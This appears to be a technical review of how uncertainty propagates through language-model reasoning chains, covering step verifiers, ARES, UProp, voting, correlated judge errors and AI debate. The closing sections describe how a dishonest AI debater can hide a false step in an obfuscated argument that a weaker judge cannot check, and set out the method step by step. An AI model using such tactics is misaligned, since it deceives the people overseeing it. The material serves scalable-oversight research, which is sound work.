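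Training labels strongly affect what a verifier's step scores measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on three kinds of labels. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier finds errors, the model scored 40.1 when trained on labels from continuations, 46.5 with a judge model's labels, and 56.5 with human labels, although the human-labeled set was the smallest. The order was reversed in best-of-8 selection, with 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%. The selection differences are small, but a verifier can get better at choosing answers without getting better at finding errors.

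The two targets differ most on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. A verifier that predicts whether a prefix will lead to the right answer should score these solutions highly, while one that judges the steps themselves should not. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the error in about 14% of them, averaged over the four sets, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found it in 58%. The only other open verifier in the comparison to reach 50% was the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

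Agnihotri and Kapoor linked the two targets in a further experiment. They took 800 failed solutions and had the original model retry each one, four times from just before the step their verifier had flagged and four times from just after it. Retries from before the step succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% from after it. The success rate hardly changed around a randomly chosen step. So the flagged steps tended to reduce the chance of success, though the low rate before them suggests that many of these problems were too hard for the model.

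### Sound steps that rest on an earlier error

None of these results shows whether a verifier detects that a later, locally valid step rests on an earlier mistake. ProcessBench tests only whether a verifier can find the first error. Training data often leaves out the later steps too. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues discarded everything after it. A verifier trained this way has no examples of valid inferences from false premises, so it has to extrapolate when it scores them.

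The gap does little harm if the verifier catches the original error and the user multiplies the scores or takes the minimum. In the notice example, a score of 0.05 for the wrong start date keeps the chain's score at 0.05 or below, even if the conclusion gets 0.99 for following correctly from that date. Using the last step's score for the whole chain would give 0.99, so that rule is safe only if the verifier also gives low scores to later steps that depend on an earlier error.

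If the verifier gives the wrong start date a high score, perhaps because it misreads the contract the same way the solver did, no rule for combining the scores can recover the missing uncertainty. If it gives the date an intermediate score, it still needs a way to carry that uncertainty into its score for the conclusion. A method called ARES tries to do this by judging each step using only the earlier steps it has found to be sound.

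## Methods that pass uncertainty from step to step

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method for catching errors that a step inherits from earlier ones. In the paper's example, a model copies 2/5 from the question as 3/5, makes a mistake in the algebra, and then correctly solves the resulting equation, 5x = 9x − 20, to get x = 5. A judge that checks the last line only against the line before it may well approve that last line.

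ARES starts from a list of claims. *Base claims* are the facts the model received, such as the text of the question, and the user gives each one a probability of being sound. *Derived claims* are the steps the model wrote. ARES also needs an *entailment model*, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a set of premises supports a claim. In the main experiments, this was a language model that chose among seven ratings, such as "likely", which counted as 0.8.

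ARES then goes through the chain many times. Each run has four stages.

1. Keep each base claim with the probability the user gave it, and otherwise drop it.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the remaining claims support the first derived claim, and record the number.
3. Keep that derived claim with a probability equal to the recorded number.
4. Do the same for each later claim, using only the claims that are still present in this run.

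ARES scores a claim by averaging the numbers recorded for it over all the runs. This average estimates the claim's expected support across every combination of earlier claims that might survive. Twenty earlier claims have more than a million such combinations, so ARES samples them.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose the notice certainly went out on 3 May, but the contract page is a bad scan. The model writes:

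1. The period began on 1 April.
2. It lasted 30 days, so the deadline was 1 May.
3. So the notice was late.

The entailment model gives step 1 a support of 0.8. Step 2 gets 0.8 when step 1 is present and 0.2 when it is not. Step 3 gets 1 when the deadline from step 2 is present and 0.2 when it is not.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Chance of this combination | Support for step 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
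| Kept | Kept | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Kept | Dropped | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Dropped | Kept | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |

The contributions add up to about 0.74, the score for step 3. Steps 1 and 2 have scores of 0.80 and 0.68. A judge that accepted both earlier steps as fact would score step 3 at 1.

This is the rule of total probability, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 at the last step. If the entailment model gave no support when an earlier step was missing, only the first row would count and the score would be the plain product, 0.64.

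However, dropping a claim is different from supposing that it is false. If 0.2 is the probability that the notice was late when the stated deadline is wrong, then 0.74 is the correct answer probability. But ARES has the entailment model judge lateness from the other claims alone, with the deadline left out rather than assumed wrong. A strict entailment model might return 0, because the remaining claims don't establish lateness, and the score would then be too low. A model that estimated the probability of lateness would return about 0.74, since the deadline might still be 1 May. The score would then be 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.74, or about 0.92, because ARES would double-count the chance that the deadline is right.

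When ARES drops a written claim in a run, every later step that relies on that claim loses it, so the errors in those steps are correlated, as they should be. But ARES misses shared causes that nobody wrote down. In the network with the badly scanned page, learning that the start date was wrong also made the length of the period doubtful. When ARES drops the start date, nothing in the entailment model's input indicates that the page may be illegible.

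You et al. also require that later steps have no effect on how earlier ones are judged. This protects a sound step from a later mistake, but it rules out the kind of reasoning that the Rhode Island court overlooked in the marina case, where the explosion was itself evidence of fumes.

### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. Suppose there are m derived claims, and we want every estimated score to be within ε of its true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of runs must be at least

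ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For the three steps above, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 205 runs. Ten steps need only 265, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one claim, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more after N runs is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding this limit over the m claims gives an upper limit on the chance that any estimate is off by that much, just as adding the premises' uncertainties gives an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty in Adams's theorem.

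The "true value" in this guarantee is the score ARES would give after infinitely many runs with the same entailment model. If that model wrongly gives 0.9 to a bad inference, more runs only bring the score closer to the wrong number. The guarantee covers sampling error, but not whether the base claims are true, whether the entailment model is right, or how often steps with a score of 0.74 are sound.

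In the experiments, the choice of entailment model changed ARES's scores but not its guarantee. On DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning chains, ARES scored 0.71 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which too often classified the next claim as supported.

### Where ARES helps

Those figures are *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The team marked a step as unsound if its score fell below a threshold chosen on separate examples. The table compares ARES with two simpler ways of using GPT-4o-mini.

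| Test | ARES | Judging each step, given all earlier ones | Judging the whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of thought) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial proofs) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

ARES's large gains are on the two sets the team built to contain inherited errors. In ClaimTrees, each step applies a rule such as "from SG, derive C6", and one rule the chain needs is missing from the list. In one example, the model applies a nonexistent rule from AZ to SG, then correctly applies a real rule from SG to C6. ARES gave both steps a score of 0. The judge that treated all earlier steps as true rejected the first step but gave the second a score of 1. On ClaimTrees chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods fell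 to between 0.3 and 0.4.

On the two natural datasets, judging each step with all the earlier steps present worked almost as well as ARES. You et al. explain that errors in these datasets seldom spread, and that annotators did not always mark them when they did. With Qwen3-4B, simpler methods beat ARES on three of the four datasets. The advantage of ARES on real chains therefore depends on how often errors spread in them, which these benchmarks do not establish.

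Another experiment tested whether the last step's score can be used to judge the whole chain. The team took pairs of PRMBench solutions, one correct and one altered to contain a mistake, and tried to pick the correct one. Using the last step's score, ARES was right 66% of the time, and the judge that accepted all earlier steps was right 24% of the time. Using the average score of all the steps, ARES was right 73% of the time and that judge 79%.

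### UProp: inherited doubt about decisions

ARES checks whether a step has support. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how unsure a model is about what to do next in tasks that require a series of actions, such as searches or computer commands. It uses *entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible decisions. Entropy is 0 if one decision is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely.

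Some of the uncertainty about a decision remains even when the earlier decisions are known. The rest comes from not knowing which earlier decisions the model would make:

total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + information the earlier decisions give about this one.

Duan and colleagues call the two parts *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* uncertainty. The extrinsic part is a sum of *mutual information* terms, one for each earlier decision. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

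The smudged postmark shows why separating intrinsic from inherited uncertainty is useful. The model reads the date as 3 May in 70% of its chains and as 3 April in the rest. Once a chain has stated the date, the model treats it as fact, so the intrinsic uncertainty of its verdict is 0. But across all chains the verdict has an entropy of 0.88 bits, all inherited from the date. A method that measured only the uncertainty of the last decision would find none.

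Measuring the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every alternative at every step. The number of alternatives grows exponentially, so UProp samples them.

1. At each step, the model proposes ten possible decisions.
2. One of them, picked at random, becomes the actual decision, and the model continues from there.
3. The whole process repeats until there are ten complete sequences.

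To find how much a step inherits, UProp needs to know what the model would have done after the decisions it did not pick. It never runs those branches. It assumes that an alternative similar to the chosen decision would have led to the same next step, and gives dissimilar alternatives almost no weight. Everything about the next step then cancels out of the formula, leaving

inherited uncertainty ≈ −log(sum of the alternatives' similarity weights).

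The estimate therefore measures how varied the proposals were at the earlier step, whether or not that variety affects the later one. If the model would reach the same verdict from any of the dates, the true mutual information would be zero. UProp's estimate would not reflect this, so it does not account for the possibility that β is as high as α. UProp also judges similarity by comparing the text of the actions, so two searches with different keywords count as different even if they find the same page.

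Another problem with UProp is that it counts the same uncertainty twice when it combines the steps, much as multiplying prefix success scores does. Duan and colleagues add the intrinsic and inherited parts at every step and present the sum as the uncertainty of the whole sequence, but by the chain rule, that uncertainty is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone. In the postmark example, the date and the verdict together have 0.88 bits of uncertainty, because the date determines the verdict. Adding the inherited part gives 1.76 bits.

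The sum would also grow with the length of the sequence, so UProp divides it by a correction. With the published correction, the score is an average of the steps' intrinsic uncertainties that gives more weight to steps with more inherited uncertainty relative to their own. Inherited uncertainty can therefore lower the score. For example, if the verdict has 0.01 bits of intrinsic uncertainty and 0.88 bits of inherited uncertainty, it gets 89 times the weight of the date, and the score is 0.02 bits. An equal average of the intrinsic parts would be about 0.45 bits. Free text rarely has so little entropy, so the effect may be milder in practice, but the score cannot be read as an amount of uncertainty or converted into a probability.

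UProp can still rank answers. On 144 tasks in a Linux system, it had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simple alternative, which averages entropy across the steps. On 200 questions from StrategyQA, which the models answered by searching Wikipedia, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. All five models are now old, and UProp was not the best method for every one of them.

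Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by four to seven percentage points. The drop suggests that inheritance helps, but it probably exaggerates how much, because the reduced version also did worse than a simple average of entropies. The UProp paper did not test calibration. A model that makes the same mistake in all its samples will have low uncertainty even though it is wrong.

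### Weighted averages of step confidence

A simpler approach gives some steps more influence than others. SAUP, a method from 2024, weights the uncertainty at each step so that doubt at a pivotal step counts for more. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these "situational weights". According to Duan and colleagues, SAUP predicts the weights with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, and training it requires correct answers from the same kind of task. Adams and Levine also weighted premises by how essential they were, and their weighted sum gives a proven limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, a guarantee that weights learned from examples lack.

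Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, carry a single number along the chain. They first work out a confidence q for each step by averaging the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The average leaves out tokens with only weak links to the previous step, as measured by *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to relate tokens to one another. The running confidence is then

p(new) = δ × q + (1 − δ) × p(old),

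where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last value is the confidence in the answer.

This has the same form as the recursion in α and β, with β = δq and α = 1 − δ(1 − q). If δ is 0.4 and q is 0.95, then β is 0.38 and α is 0.98. The method therefore allows for a right answer after a wrong step, but the size of that allowance depends on a tuning constant and how fluently the model writes. It would make the same allowance for the exact total of an invoice, where the true β is close to 0, as for whether the total exceeds £1,000.

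The effect of one low-confidence step also fades, even when it shouldn't. Suppose six steps have confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. With δ at 0.4, the running confidence falls to 0.69 at the third step and recovers to 0.89 by the sixth. If these confidences were the probabilities that each step is right, the probability that all six are right could be no higher than 0.30.

Despite this, the method was well calibrated for final answers in most of its tests. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, its expected calibration error was 0.036 with Qwen3-8B and 0.051 with Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.101 and 0.095 for the best rival methods. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, its error was lower than the best rival's with Qwen3-8B (0.051 against 0.064) but slightly higher with Gemma3-12B (0.110 against 0.101). The best values of δ were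 mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 and varied with the model and the questions. Mao and Venkat do not report choosing δ on separate data, so some of the method's advantage may come from fitting δ to the test data.

### Using the links between steps

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the answer probability directly. A small network computes a first confidence from the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. A separate judge model checks whether each intermediate claim has support in the source text, fits with the previous steps and helps establish the conclusion. A final stage, trained on answers marked right or wrong, uses these verdicts to adjust the confidence.

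This does not need an explicit β, because the training examples include right answers with faulty steps. If such answers are common, the final stage can learn to lower its confidence only slightly when it finds a fault. But it learns an average over the training questions, and β may be quite different for a new kind of question.

With Llama-3.1-8B, ChainUQ separated right from wrong answers slightly better than every competing method on four sets of questions. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.759, against 0.749 for the next best method. On that set, its adjustment for faulty steps gave a calibration error of 0.011, against 0.020 for a standard correction that ignores the steps. On two of the other three sets, at least one simpler correction had a lower calibration error.

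The Brier score on HotpotQA fell much further, from 0.157 to 0.049. However, the same judge checked the steps and marked the final answers right or wrong. Its verdicts on the steps may partly predict how it marked the answers, so some of the improvement could come from the judge's consistency across the two tasks.

*Stepwise Confidence Attribution* requires no access to the model's internal activity. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*. They sample many solutions to a question and use the known answer to pick out the correct ones. A step gets high confidence if most of the correct solutions contain a similar step. For example, two solutions may work out the cost of some pencils and the cost of some notebooks in a different order, but both have to include the two costs.

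A second version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. It finds the parts that a solution shares with correct ones and trains a network to recognise such parts in new solutions without needing the answer. Using step confidence to tell a model where to look for its mistake raised the success rate of self-correction by up to 13.5% over feedback on the answer alone.

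The scores help find suspect steps, but Liu and colleagues state that a score measures a step's contribution to a correct answer rather than a subjective probability. Training in the graph version also pushes scores towards 0 or 1. A sound but unusual step may get a low score, and a mistake shared by many solutions that reach the right answer by luck may get a high one. The graph helps match steps across solutions, but uncertainty about one step does not pass along the graph's links to the next.

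Mukherjee et al. proposed *premise-linked chains* in 2025. These chains record which earlier statements each step uses, so that a judge can check the step against those statements alone. You et al. consider this approach brittle when errors spread. A yes-or-no verdict on each premise can't express that a premise is 70% likely to be right.

*Conformal* methods delete every claim that scores below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that at least a chosen share of the edited answers, such as 90%, contain no false claim. For reasoning, a conformal method can also delete any claim that rests on a deleted one. This removes a true conclusion whenever one of its supporting claims is deleted, as if β were 0. The 90% is an average over questions similar to the labelled ones, so the share can be far lower on hard questions.

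### How the methods compare

| Method | Allows for a right answer after a wrong step (β) | Handles shared sources of error | What the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Partly, using support when the step is missing instead of false | Only sources written as claims | Expected support, with calibration untested |
| UProp | No | No, since repeated mistakes look like certainty | A ranking |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | Yes, but a tuning constant largely sets the amount | No | An answer confidence, calibrated in most tests |
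| ChainUQ | Yes, as an average learned from examples | Only if the training examples show their effects | An answer probability |
| Stepwise Confidence Attribution | No | No, since a common mistake can look like agreement | A ranking of steps |
| Conformal filtering | No | On average, if new questions resemble the labelled ones | A limit on how often errors remain |

ARES comes closest to the theory because its formula covers every combination of earlier claims, but it would need an entailment model that can accurately judge each conclusion assuming a particular premise is false. The methods with the best evidence of calibration, Recurrent Confidence Chain and ChainUQ, largely ignore the structure of the argument and fit the final confidence score to how often answers are right. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether to trust an answer, but it does not show how confidence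 should change if a reader corrects step 2.

### What gets lost between components

A score may also pass from one program to another. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. The search component finds rules for employees but little about contractors, and records poor coverage. The language model drafts an answer with some internal confidence, and the system uses a version of that confidence to decide whether to involve a person. That person may see only a warning that the policy seems incomplete.

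Xia and colleagues identify three ways in which a score can lose its meaning during such transfers, even if the number itself was accurate.

- In *semantic drift*, converting a score into another form changes what it means. A model's probability for an exact sentence, for example, becomes its "confidence" that the sentence is true.
- In *object drift*, a later component takes the score to be about something else. A verifier gives 0.95 to the step that reads the postmark, and the next program treats 0.95 as the probability that the notice was late.
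- In *role mismatch*, a score that was good enough for one purpose serves a more demanding one. A score that ranks answers well may be a poor basis for releasing every answer above 0.9 without review.

Object drift also explains the large calibration errors that Park and colleagues found when they read step-correctness scores as chances of eventual success.

Single numbers are easy to pass between programs but carry little information. Xia and colleagues point out that richer forms, such as a range of probabilities, are harder to pass on because the receiving component must be able to use them. They recommend passing each score with a record of what it is about, where it came from and which decisions it can support.

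Such a record would not determine how to combine the scores, because the scores don't show how the evidence behind them is related. Suppose two calibrated components each start from even odds and conclude that the notice was 70% likely to be late. If both relied on the same diary entry, the combined probability is still 70%. If their evidence is conditionally independent, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

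Xia and colleagues know of no general conditions under which scores stay calibrated after a system aggregates them, or under which a score keeps its meaning when one model passes it to another. They list this as an open problem. Researchers have proved some guarantees for systems that use one kind of model throughout, such as limits on the estimated probability that an agent will break a rule. Extending these guarantees to systems whose components use different kinds of score remains unsolved.

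## Repeated samples, independent checks and debate

Shared evidence also matters when someone checks a chain of reasoning to recover the confidence lost over its steps. Passing a check adds confidence only if a faulty chain is less likely to pass than a sound one. A second model with the same blind spot as the first may approve faulty and sound chains equally often.

### Majority votes

A cheap check is to have the model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and each sample is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five samples are right is

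0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

With enough samples, this would come as close to 1 as anyone wanted.

Now suppose that every sample gives the same wrong answer on 5% of questions. If each sample is right 84% of the time on the other questions, its overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of five samples is then right 92% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 95%.

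Shared errors also make a unanimous vote less convincing. If errors were independent, five matching answers would be right 99.9% of the time. With the shared error, they are right only 89% of the time, because every misleading question produces a unanimous wrong vote. A four-to-one vote is right 99% of the time, because a dissenting sample rules out a misleading question. Real questions rarely mislead every sample, so the effect will usually be weaker.

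Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of five independent samples is right 32% of the time.

Agreement between chains is stronger evidence for their answer than for their steps. In the notice example, one chain might misread the date and another the length of the period, and both might still conclude that the notice was late. Their agreement makes it more probable that the notice was late, though neither chain is sound.

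### How often models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several does not reliably avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. On average, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

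*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 with ten options each, so no vote among those models could have been right on more than about 98.7% of the questions. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of the 160, so many of these questions were probably too hard for models of that time. The answer key may also have been wrong for some of them.

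Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and c is the correlation between their errors, then

p(both accept) = p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product rule for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. In a test of 15 open models from five families, one type of probe of the models' internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

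Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, 8.2%. Cutting each judge's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would help more, lowering the figure to 6.8%. The measured benefit of pairing judges from different families was also small. Both judges accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs.

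Adding more judges may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. The contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but the other 4 errors look like correct judgements. This method will therefore detect few of the errors shared by models that rarely contradict themselves.

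These experiments had two models judge the same fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when a verifier grades a solver's own reasoning. The value of the check then depends on how often the verifier accepts *this solver's* mistakes. Suppose the solver is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability that the answer is right to 95%. If the verifier makes many of the same mistakes as the solver and accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the ratio is only about 1.3, and the probability rises to 84%. Testing the verifier on mistakes made by other models, or planted by researchers, could miss this difference.

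### A vote at every step

Voting on whole solutions fails when the chain is so long that hardly any sample is right throughout. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead held a vote at every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The goal was to make no wrong moves, so success depended on the probability that every step was right.

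At each move, MAKER works as follows.

1. It gives a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects more answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next copy of the model.

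The system completed all the moves without an error.

The arithmetic explains why such a small lead was enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The first answer to get k votes ahead is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

This is Bayes' theorem starting from even odds. Each vote by which an answer leads multiplies its odds of being correct by p / (1 − p). Raising the resulting probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution.

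| Lead required | If 1% of answers are wrong | If 0.1% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 votes | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

For answers of ordinary length, Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in a thousand. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

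The method needs small steps because votes count only if copies of the model give the same answer. If each copy had to produce 1,000 moves, with 99% accuracy on each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right. Small steps also let each copy start with a short prompt and no record of the earlier moves. In a single long chain, the model would read all its earlier output, including any mistakes.

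Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. One step where the model usually makes the same mistake would ruin the whole solution, and requiring a larger lead would make that failure more likely. In a preliminary test, the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But at an error rate of one in a thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily have missed a modest tendency to repeat them.

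In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these repeated errors. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and it kept generating text.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, the position of the disks contained everything the next step needed, and a program could check whether two answers matched. But legal arguments about a late notice rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they agree, and it could make mistakes too. Meyerson and colleagues also point out that devising a strategy is harder to divide and compare than carrying one out.

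### Proofs checked by computer

For claims that can be stated formally, computer-checked proof is a much stronger check on individual steps. A *proof assistant* such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a wrong step even if every language model would have approved it. Once it accepts a proof, the probability that all the steps are correct is 1, apart from a small risk of faults in the checking software.

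The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what people think it does. The classification of finite simple groups is a good example. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called *sporadic* groups.

van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented a statement of this theorem in Lean without a proof. The statement depends on definitions that people had to write, including explicit descriptions of several sporadic groups. Lean cannot tell whether a definition describes the group that mathematicians have in mind. A completed proof offers some protection, because a list with one group described wrongly would probably leave out a real group, and the theorem would then be false. But if a definition of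 one of the families were too broad, the theorem could be true and say much less than it seemed to.

van Doorn's library also used an axiom that lets Lean accept any claim without proof. That was reasonable for a collection of statements, but a reader who wants a proof has to check that it does not rely on such an axiom.

Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* gives the proof's length as 15,000 pages. When mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, the part on *quasithin* groups still had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, and the theorem turned out to be correct.

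Multiplying probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance that the theorem was true. If each page had an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error, 15,000 pages would have about a one in three million chance of containing none. The proof was faulty when mathematicians announced it, but its conclusion was true. In the terms used for chains of claims, β was well above zero, because mathematicians can often repair a faulty step without changing the result.

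In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the theorem's history as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Because experts had worked on this theorem for decades, we can infer little from its survival about how often a language model's faulty proof has a true conclusion.

For the notice, Lean could confirm that 30 days from 1 April end before 3 May, but not that the notice went out on 3 May.

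### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate* is one proposal for handling claims that nobody can formalise. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that two AI systems could argue in front of a judge less capable than either. One debater would point to a weak step and the other would defend it with smaller claims, until they reached a claim simple enough for the judge to decide without following the whole argument.

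This works only if the honest debater can find the weak step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Standard tests show that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has such factors picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then divide each range into smaller ones, so that almost every individual claim is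 true.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through that example, because factoring is known to be hard. They also give a general method in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks an unrelated claim A with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then supports each with two more claims in the same way, giving four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

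As in the lottery paradox, the small doubts add up to 1, and the claims cannot all be true. A judge who multiplied the claims' probabilities as if the claims were independent would put the chance that all of them are true at 37%.

Spot checks help very little. If the judge checks 100 of the 1,024 claims at random, the false one will be among them about 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the judge finds nothing wrong, just as with an honest argument of the same length. A hundred checks that find no error therefore favour the honest argument by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

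Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

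1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in dispute.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities tests whether they agree with the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim. On average, the prover gains if they disagree in the direction it predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
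5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim in dispute, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 30%. The prover objects that this is too low and offers three subclaims, all true. If the estimator gives the subclaims high probabilities, they are inconsistent with the 30%, and the prover gains. If it gives them low probabilities to stay consistent, the prover picks the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth and continues from there. Eventually the estimator must either contradict itself or have its estimate checked by the human judge. The rewards grow in later rounds, so the prover's final gain outweighs any earlier losses.

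Suppose the prover is dishonest and offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 75% probability of being true and assign zero probability to all four being true together. Those probabilities are consistent with rejecting the main claim, so the estimator can reject it without knowing which subclaim is false. The prover cannot show that any of the 75% figures is wrong in a particular direction, so it gains almost nothing on average.

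The proof shows that an honest prover will earn at least a certain reward on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer all its subclaims correctly and its argument is *stable*. It also shows that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that lies on 10% of questions can therefore earn only about 90% as much as an honest one.

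The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, but only on average over many questions. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. Each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only small errors in its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to these errors. The table gives ρ for three ways a conclusion might depend on 99 scientific papers.

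| How the conclusion depends on the papers | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most papers must support it, and 66 do | about 4 |
| Most papers must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| Every paper must support it, and all 99 do | 99 |

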